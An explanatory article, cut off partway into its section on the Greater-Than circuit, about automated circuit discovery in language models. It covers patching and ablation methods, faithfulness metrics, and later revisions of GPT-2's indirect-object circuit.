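# What counts as genuine understanding from automated circuit discovery in language models

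## How circuits are found and what understanding one could mean

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right person's name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the weights (the numbers that determine its output), and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. A discovery method disturbs parts of the trained network and keeps the small set on which the behaviour seems to depend. Researchers call that set and the connections between its parts a circuit.

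Finding a circuit and understanding it are different things. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that software now does much of the finding, but explaining what the parts do is still laborious and has no standard procedure.

### A transformer as a graph

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector. They read it, compute something and add the result:

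vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this property lets researchers split a computation into contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

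Most of the early circuits consist of attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value vector at that key's position. The head then writes the weighted sum into the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and the values and an output matrix determine what information it moves to the current position.

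Since every component reads from one shared sum and adds to it, the model is easy to draw as a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from each component to any later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so its graph includes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

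The induction circuit is about the smallest useful example, with two attention heads as nodes and one edge between them. Given the letters A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C. The earlier head, called the previous-token head, writes information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also records that B came before it. At the second B, the later head, called the induction head, uses this record to attend to the position holding C and raises C's logit.

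The definition leaves researchers to choose both the nodes and the prompts. A node can be a whole head, a head at one position in the sentence, or a single neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. On this view, a circuit found on sentences about people handing things to each other at first supports a claim only about those sentences.

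### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is the value a component outputs on a given prompt, and patching replaces it with that component's value from another prompt. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as three runs of the model.

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has Mary as the giver, so the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter measures the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". With invented numbers, let it be 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. For the third run the experimenter feeds in the corrupted prompt again but gives one head the output it had on the clean prompt, and lets everything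 downstream recompute. The logit difference comes out at 2. The share restored is

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

Such a percentage is easy to overinterpret. Shares for different heads need not add up to 100%, because one head's effect may travel through another. Barez and colleagues also point out that the fraction becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same score, because the denominator is then close to zero, and that it can rise above 100% or fall below 0%. The prompt pair also determines what the experiment can detect. A head that only registers the presence of two names gives much the same output on both of these prompts, so patching it changes little, even if the model relies on it heavily.

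The swap also works in the opposite direction, by inserting the corrupted value into a run on the clean prompt. Rai and colleagues explain that this version, called noising, finds components that are necessary for the behaviour, while denoising, which restores clean values, finds components that are sufficient to bring some of it back. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the name, noising only one changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer.

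To test an edge, researchers use path patching, which lets the altered value reach only one chosen destination. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates this test by working backwards from the output, patching each edge in turn and deleting it if the score changes by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass instead of a separate run for each edge. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges can be switched off. All of these methods output a set of edges or components, sometimes with a number for each, but none describes what an edge carries.

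### Ablation, and how researchers score a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. This removal, called ablation, means replacing each component's output with a substitute value, because a component must output something.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results and note that 0 is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts but keeps what they share, so the reference set matters as much as the method. When Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice, they averaged over sentences with three different names, because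 averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that some name repeats.

An average can also be a value that the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie on a circle. The mean of these outputs is at the centre, where no real output lies, so a model given this mean may fail only because the value is unusual. Resampling ablation instead inserts the component's actual output on another prompt. This keeps each individual value realistic, but the result depends on which prompt the experimenter sampled.

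With an ablation chosen, one can run the circuit alone. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) for that of the circuit with everything else ablated. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model, and the formulas for it vary. Wang and colleagues use the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. A common alternative is the share of the logit difference recovered,

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

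where F(∅) is the score with every component ablated. Let the full model score 3, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model −1. The gap is 1 and the share recovered is 75%. Dividing the circuit's score by the model's, which is also a common habit, gives 67%. All three figures describe the same circuit.

Other researchers compare whole probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They often report it with a minus sign, so that higher is better. The KL divergence and the logit difference can lead to different conclusions about a circuit. For example, the full model might give "Mary" 60%, "John" 3% and all other words 37%, while the circuit gives "Mary" 20%, "John" 1% and all other words 79%. "Mary" is twenty times as likely as "John" in both, so the logit difference is about 3 in both and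 the circuit looks perfect by that measure. But the KL divergence, counting all the other words as one outcome, is about 0.41, because the circuit gives the two names a combined probability of only 21%, compared with 63% in the full model.

A perfect faithfulness score can still hide a missing half. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical, separate chains of components, either of which produces the answer. Someone who finds only the first chain has a circuit that performs as well as the model. The flaw shows when the experimenter deletes that chain from both: the circuit is now empty and scores nothing, while the model carries on with the second chain. Hence their test of completeness, which is whether a circuit contains every component that the model uses for the behaviour. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference

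|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Minimality is the converse demand that every component in the circuit be needed. Here too redundancy gets in the way. In a circuit that contains both chains, deleting one component does no harm because the other chain takes over, and a naive test would call that component superfluous. So the criterion is that for each component v there must be some set K of other components whose prior removal makes v matter:

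|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large for some K

Researchers can't fully check whether a circuit is complete unless it is very small, because they would have to test every subset of its components. A circuit with 26 components has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million. Researchers therefore test only a sample, and a circuit can pass all of those tests and still be incomplete.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful when it is both necessary and sufficient, which is a stricter standard than matching the model's score. In their own evaluation scheme, "attribution faithfulness" is whether a method's importance scores agree with the measured effects of intervening, and "completeness" is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. They add that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance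 in behaviour, but they cite no study for this figure. A faithfulness score is close to meaningless without its formula, ablation and prompts. Even with them, it has weaknesses that researchers can expose only by testing on circuits known in advance.

### Features in place of heads

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and single neurons are often no clearer, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. A transcoder uses similar features to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers can replace the MLP blocks with transcoders and trace, for a single prompt, how features influence one another and the output. The result is an attribution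 graph, whose nodes are easier to read than attention heads. However, the graph describes a substitute that only approximates the original model, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the features are not a unique way of dividing up the model's activity.

### "This head matters" and "this head copies names"

Everything so far concerns localization, which means finding the parts that matter. Explanation means stating what those parts compute and how they combine. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, as a single head in GPT-2 small shows.

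Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits, and the logit difference dropped sharply for the head labelled 9.9 and two others. This supports the claim that these heads matter for choosing the name, but does not yet show that they copy names. A head that pushed down the wrong name or had memorised a handful of common names would produce the same drop.

So the researchers tested directly whether the heads copy names. The heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The most telling test didn't use the sentence task. The researchers took the model's internal vector for a name, passed it through the matrices that determine what a head writes, as though the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether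 the name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases for all three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. This result is expected if the heads copy names, but not if they push down the wrong name. The paper omits checks of the claimed function for some other heads, citing lack of time, so labels that look alike in the diagram rest on unequal evidence.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a web guide to evaluating interpretability claims, treats a label like "name mover" for an attention head as a hypothesis. It proposes testing whether the weights fit the label and whether the head does the same thing on inputs outside the task. This is sound advice because once a head has a name, readers tend to assume it does what the name describes.

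Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role, using a case from neuroscience. Silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so the first experiment alone overstated what the region does. Similarly, later components in a transformer partly compensate for an ablated head, so the measured effect combines the head's contribution with the reaction of the rest of the model. Hu and colleagues propose stating the supposed operation beforehand and deriving from it where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. Even when the role of each part is correctly identified, further interventions on the paths between the parts are needed to find out how the roles depend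 on one another.

Causal scrubbing is an established way to test a full hypothesis about a circuit. The researcher writes down what each component supposedly computes, then replaces its activation with one from a different input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If a head carries only the identity of a name, replacing its output with its output from another sentence with the same name in that role should preserve the behaviour. If the behaviour breaks, the head was carrying something that the hypothesis left out.

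Beyond claiming that a circuit matters and has a job, one can claim that knowing the job lets someone predict or change what the model does. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this with human participants. Two groups predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, but only one sees the explanation, and the difference in their accuracy is the explanation's utility. If 70% of predictions were right with the explanation and 55% without it, its utility would be 15 percentage points. They concede that such studies are expensive and that the result depends on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may make no sense to a doctor.

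### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Philosophers of science have long discussed mechanistic explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, summarise this tradition as defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. In a transformer, the entities would be the components, the activities would be operations such as copying, and the edges would supply the organisation. A discovery algorithm outputs entities and some organisation, but no activities. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes how the life sciences first break a phenomenon into sub-functions (decomposition) and then assign each sub-function to a part (localisation). Automated discovery tends to find the parts before anyone has identified the sub-functions.

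Williams and colleagues argue more broadly that some of the field's open problems are partly conceptual, so more experiments will not settle them. Their example of the word "feature" is persuasive. Some researchers use it for a pattern inside the model and others for the property of the input that the pattern represents, and a dispute about which features a model has may result from this ambiguity. They also reject a sharp opposition between mechanism and behaviour. A part's role is its contribution to what the whole system does, and odd failures in edge cases are among the best clues to the procedure the system uses.

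Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions. It must concern the network and not, say, the software that samples words from it (model-level), and it must refer to real entities inside the model (ontic). It must also give a step-by-step chain from cause to effect, not just a correlation or a general law (causal-mechanistic), and make predictions that could fail (falsifiable).

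They then distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. The two differ because two procedures can give the same answers by different routes. Matching the steps is not enough for understanding either, because a complete copy of the network would match them perfectly without helping anyone understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this by tying understanding to compression. On their account, a good explanation uses regularities to put the observations in a shorter form from which one can recover them or predict new ones. They grant that compression is not sufficient, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. They also acknowledge that the whole enterprise rests on the conjecture that people can understand the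 procedures networks learn.

The philosophers disagree about whether a model has a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model has a unique idealised explanation for researchers to approximate. Williams and colleagues deny that there is one true way to decompose a network, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. A group of heads and the features that pass between them can both appear in correct explanations, just as a cell and its molecules can, but this doesn't justify accepting two contradictory accounts of the same head.

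For choosing between competing accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability of the data already seen, given the explanation; fruitfulness is the same for data that were not available when someone devised it. Unification is the power to connect separate observations, simplicity comes in several versions from counting entities to program length, and lawfulness is an appeal to general principles about networks. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy against complexity,

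log(accuracy) − complexity

One framework treats falsifiability as essential for any scientific explanation, and simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between rival explanations. An account that says a head copies names, except after a comma, except when the name is long, is easy to vary, because it gains another exception each time it fails. The framework's formulas are less precise for circuits than they appear, since a label such as "name mover" assigns no probabilities to anything, so they are more useful as sources of questions.

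### Five questions for any circuit

1. Does the account name roles? The mechanist tradition requires activities as well as parts, and a role needs evidence beyond the patching result that drew attention to the component.

2. Does it hold on new inputs? This is the demand for fruitfulness. New examples from the same template are a weak test, because the discovery method has in effect seen them already. Different wording, or a different task that should call on the same operation, is a stronger one.

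3. Does it predict failures? Anyone who knows how a procedure works should be able to say where it breaks. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to write sentences on which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name far more often than usual. A correct prediction of this kind carries more weight than another success on ordinary prompts, since a list of important heads would not have yielded it.

4. Does it exclude rivals? Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recount how two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, until a third found both partly right but not comparable, because their experimental methods differed. High scores had not prevented the conflict. Even the choice of parts may be open, for as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes, several distinct circuits can implement the same behaviour. The useful experiment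 is therefore one on which the competing accounts predict different results.

5. Does it add something that was not known? An account can be correct and still repeat what researchers had put into the search, or what a few minutes of trying out prompts would have revealed. Wang and colleagues admit as much about their misleading sentences, which they think someone could have found without the circuit, given enough effort. The fair comparison is with what a competent person would have learned in the same time without the tool, and a faithfulness score contains no information about that.

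## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and its later revisions

Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, and several groups have since re-examined their circuit with new tools and new sentences. The task, indirect object identification, was used in the patching example, where "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice and the indirect object, Mary, only once. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, each with two possible name orders, using a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, and the right name's average probability was 49%.

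Wang and colleagues propose a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They attribute it to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Each head's label gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both counted from zero.

### One sentence through seven classes of heads

The previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) act at "went", the word after the first "John", and record there that "John" came just before. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less sharply, 0.10) attend back to the first "John" and record its position. The induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and two weaker ones, 5.8 and 5.9) provide the same information indirectly, by using the record at "went" to find that word and attend to it. Later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name has occurred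 before, whereas an induction head would normally promote "went" as the next word.

At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for subject) put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their output enters the queries of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, partly offsetting the name movers. The remaining class, eight backup name movers, normally contributes little. Wang and colleagues discovered these heads when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name.

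The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal identifies where that name first stood. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched these heads with their output on altered sentences. If the altered sentence begins "When John and Mary", the repeated name is still John, but its first occurrence now stands where the original sentence has "Mary". After this replacement the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model preferred "John". Across six combinations of intact and altered signals, the results came close to

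logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each signal counts as 1 if intact and −1 if reversed, and the token signal counts as 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. By this measure, the position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. Wang and colleagues did not know what form the position signal takes, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Their reason was that a longer opening, which shifts both occurrences equally, barely changed the result (from 3.56 to 3.57).

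### How the circuit scored

With every other attention head mean-ablated, the circuit's 26 heads produced a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Later work found that this circuit's score changes with the ablation method. The test also left all the MLP blocks intact, and the explanation of the circuit gives them no role, even though removing every MLP block after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

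A simpler circuit of 13 heads did even better on faithfulness, with a gap to the full model of only 0.1. It left out the backup heads, the negative heads, and the weaker induction and duplicate-token heads. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at once, from each circuit and from the model. The 26-head circuit and the model then changed by similar amounts, but the model did much better than the 13-head circuit because it still had the heads that the smaller circuit lacked.

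Both circuits did badly on a harder version of the test, in which a greedy search added heads to the removed set one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. For the 26-head circuit, the search found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets that produced these mismatches mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what their circuit was missing.

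In the minimality test, removing any head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, once a suitable set of other heads was gone. For some heads, the change was close to 1%. For example, with the name movers and negative heads already removed, taking out backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

These results support the main route from the second "John" to the answer. Later researchers studied three questions that the results left open: what purpose the negative heads serve, what form the position signal takes, and how the model behaves on sentences that don't fit the three-step procedure.

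### Negative heads and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues could describe what the negative name movers do in this task, but not why a model would have heads that work against the right answer. They speculated that these heads keep the model's confidence down, which may help in training because confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for an explanation outside the name task by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public replica of GPT-2's training text. They hypothesized that when earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour a repeat of "love". The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, earlier layers favour "Mary", which is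 the correct answer, so the same operation seems counterproductive.

Two calculations on the head's weights support this. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts that same token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, predicting the token gives the head's query its strongest match with that token's own key. Both calculations use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on real text. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived:

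effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head removed)

Here D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, and removing the head consists of mean-ablating its direct contribution to the output. The result was 76.9% overall, and 88.1% on the 1% of the text where removing the head changed the predictions most. So roughly a quarter of the head's overall effect remains unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also say they cannot specify exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

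The hypothesis accounts for why, after Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the negative heads worked less against "Mary" and 10.7 even helped. If nothing upstream promotes "Mary", these heads have little to suppress, so the knockout hurts the answer less than expected. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head changed its contribution after the knockout, and found that the two negative heads supplied 39% of the total compensation. The backup heads supplied much of the rest through a different mechanism, attending less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are gone. The hypothesis only partly explains the negative heads' compensation, because the name movers influence them only partly through the direction that represents the name in the output.

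This refines the original account, leaving the published heads and their effect on "Mary" unchanged, but "negative name mover" is a narrow label for an operation that applies to most of the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues had a hint of this, since these heads also worked against the expected token on repeated sequences of random tokens. The hedging idea still has support, because removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues leave open why such heads form.

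This result came from forming a hypothesis about one head, examining its weights and running an ablation designed to test the hypothesis, not from an automated search. McDougall and colleagues point out that an automated method may miss negative components if it looks only for those that help with a task. As the 13-head circuit shows, a circuit may leave out negative components and still score well on faithfulness.

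### The word "and" and the position signal

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the position signal in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. In layer 5, which contains induction heads, they set the features to zero one at a time. For three features, this notably reduced the logit difference. Judging from example texts, all three appeared to respond to a repeated word whose earlier occurrence was just before or just after "and". The researchers formed a new hypothesis that the signal records which side of "and" the first "John" was on.

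The original sentences could not separate the effect of a name coming second from the effect of it following "and", because all 15 templates join the two names with "and".

Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without the autoencoder, by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". They measured how much of the logit difference the model kept, with 0% defined as the result of setting those outputs to zero and 100% as the result of leaving them unchanged. In one experiment, the patched-in outputs came from sentences with different names and extra text both at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the subject. Only the side of "and" on which the repeated name first appeared stayed the same, and the model kept 93%. In the other experiment, the outputs came from sentences that differed from the originals only in using "alongside" instead of "and", and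 the model kept 43%.

The results are the reverse of what we would see if the signal were the distance between the two occurrences of "John", as Wang and colleagues had expected. Adding text between the occurrences changes that distance, while swapping one word for another of the same length does not. The second experiment also counts against the simpler idea that the model just marks the second name in the sentence. But 43% is well above zero, so Kissane and colleagues' hypothesis that the signal depends only on the position relative to "and" looks too strong.

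The new work refines the published claim, which was only that a position signal exists and comes from certain heads, and corrects the guess about distance. The automated tool helped by drawing attention to three features that nobody had been looking for, although the proof came from ordinary patching on new sentences. Kissane and colleagues also credit Keith Wynroe with independent, related observations, so the autoencoder may not have been the only way to make the discovery.

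The tool could not reproduce the whole circuit. Its reconstructions were good enough in layers 1 to 6, but not in layer 0 or from layer 7 onwards, where the S-inhibition heads and name movers are. In the last layers, replacing the real output with the reconstruction raised the logit difference. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the reconstruction was probably breaking something rather than improving the model, because the KL divergence was also high.

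Their survey of all 144 heads also complicates the head labels. For each head, they inspected the ten features most closely tied to it, and all ten belonged together in only 14 heads. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also copies digits and completes web addresses. On test sets for both tasks, ablating it did more damage than ablating any other head in layer 10. "Backup name mover" fairly describes what 10.2 does on sentences about Mary and John, but it doesn't cover the head's other functions.

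Kissane and colleagues may also have incidentally explained why the circuit contains induction head 5.5 but not its neighbour 5.1. They found that 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat, while 5.5 responds even when only one does, as in the name task, where only "John" repeats.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

The three-step procedure fails when both names occur twice, because it discards both and has no answer. Wang and colleagues used this weakness to build their misleading sentences, adding a short sentence about Mary before the final clause. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When they added a sentence about John instead, as a control, the error rate was 0.4%. Studying the circuit had revealed a real weakness, but the model was still right on more than three quarters of the sentences that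 the procedure cannot handle.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on such sentences. One set of 200 prompts inserts "Mary was happy" before the final clause. Another set of 200 adds a further sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so 1 is a perfect match.

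| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit (faithfulness) | Circuit with added edges (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

When a sentence repeats both "John" and "Mary", the original circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the scoring. On ordinary sentences, the only input that matters to the duplicate-token heads comes from the second "John", so the published circuit includes no other path into them. The mean ablation used in scoring therefore removes the path from the second "Mary". The circuit correctly answers "Mary" because it can no longer detect that her name is repeated and has only "John" to discard.

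The attention patterns support this. In the full model, head 8.6 splits its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it favours "John" by more than two to one. Nainani and colleagues call the effect S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the subject's second occurrence.

To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues repeated the original path-patching search on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads and no important new ones. The connections differed, so they added 20 edges to the original circuit's 110. Ten carry information from the second "Mary" into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and ten more are for the third "Mary". With these edges, the circuit performs worse on the task but matches the model more closely, as an explanation should.

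The model must still choose between two repeated names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually chooses correctly. Both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary comes first. Nainani and colleagues suspect that previous-token head 2.2 is responsible, since it attends much more strongly to whichever name appears first. Their evidence is mostly the head's attention pattern, and they leave the details to future work.

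They present the outcome as a success for the circuit, which generalises better than expected. That is fair for the components, but the three-step procedure does worse because it gives no answer in cases where the model is usually right. The findings fit a more gradual process in which the model suppresses each repeated name to some degree and favours the less suppressed one. Such a process would also be consistent with GPT-2 small doing slightly better than usual (3.64 against 3.55) on the control sentences with a third "John".

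The result therefore shows that the published procedure is limited in scope. The original circuit omitted the added edges only in a weak sense, since no sentence in the original set had a second "Mary" for them to carry information from. The problem appeared with new prompts, and the researchers analysed it by hand, using the original paper's method.

### Re-examinations from 2026

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the sentences more widely in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote seven variants of the task, changing features such as the number of people, active or passive wording, and whether people are identified by names or single letters. They found a circuit for each variant separately with an automated method, a refinement of edge attribution patching, and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested whether one variant's circuit worked on another,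 and counted it as a failure only if it performed worse than the second variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. In six of the seven pairs they compared in GPT-2 small, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. In the seventh pair, neither did.

Rai, Geva and Yao take such failures as evidence that the model handles different versions of one task by different mechanisms. In the work on repeated names, the original circuit also failed to match the model when "Mary" occurred twice, but the model used the same heads and the circuit lacked only a few inputs. A failed transfer could instead have a similar cause, and finding out requires examining the heads.

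In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in another family of models and found circuits that had different edges but carried out the same computation. A difference in wiring is therefore not enough to establish a second mechanism. The paper also cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the name task and found that these circuits fall into recurring families. For now, these results limit the scope of any single circuit for the name task without providing a new account of what the heads do in each variant.

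*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to audit GPT-2 small's failures on this task and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues' figure was 99.3%. The gap presumably comes from differences in the prompts and scoring, because Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model ranked "Mary" above "John". The average logit difference can also be high even when many individual failures remain to be explained.

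### When a revision is progress

A revised account of a circuit is progress if it correctly explains an observation that the old account gets wrong. Kissane and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard. Their two patching experiments tested the distance hypothesis against the "and" hypothesis, and the results clearly favoured the second.

Copy suppression is a less direct case. The hedging idea was too vague to be wrong about any particular word, so there was no failed prediction to repair. The new account improves on it by making claims that could have turned out false. It predicts which word the head will suppress and where the head will attend, it holds on ordinary text, and it explains why removing the name movers weakens the negative heads.

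Nainani and colleagues have only partly explained how the model handles sentences with two repeated names. They showed that the three-step procedure fails on these sentences, and the added edges bring the circuit closer to the model. But the revised circuit's faithfulness is 0.77, lower than the original circuit's 0.90 on ordinary sentences, and the explanation of how the model chooses between the names is only a sketch. The transfer failures that Rai, Geva and Yao report have so far exposed problems with existing explanations but have not led to better ones.

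Automation helped with only some of these revisions. A sparse autoencoder suggested the "and" hypothesis, and automated discovery made it practical to extract and compare circuits for many variants. The work on copy suppression and on repeated names needed neither. In every case, the evidence that changed the account came from text outside the original 15 templates. A tool that searches those templates more efficiently could return the same 26 heads, perhaps with a better score, without correcting any of the mistakes or filling any of the gaps. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) documents that GPT-5 can describe this circuit on request, so a language model that names the heads has not thereby discovered them.

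## Recovering the Greater-Than circuit automatically

Researchers usually test a new search algorithm on a behaviour whose circuit someone has already worked out by hand. After the name task, Greater-Than is a frequent choice. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Researchers have applied ACDC, edge attribution patching and transcoders to this task, which makes it possible to compare what each tool added to the original account.

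### The circuit found by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated sentences from this template with 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war" or "pilgrimage". Writing YY for the last two digits of the start year, they scored the model by

probability difference = P(years after YY) − P(YY and earlier years)

which runs from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. Its probabilities rise sharply just after YY and drop again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because wars and pilgrimages in its training text seldom last longer.

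For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. For a start year ending in 32, a component that normally boosts years after 32 then boosts years after 01, including wrong answers. Path patching showed that the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the output. MLP blocks process each position separately, so other components must supply the start year. Patching the inputs to these blocks identified head 9.1 again and six more heads in layers 5 to 8.

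To find out what these parts do, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts each component's output directly into logits. The heads attend to YY and promote it, which suggests that they carry the start year to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years after YY, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them. The MLP blocks therefore seem to make the comparison. MLP 8 works mostly through the later blocks. Patching its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its indirect paths.

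When the circuit ran on the real prompts and everything else ran on the 01 prompts, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. Swapping the prompts gave −36.6%.

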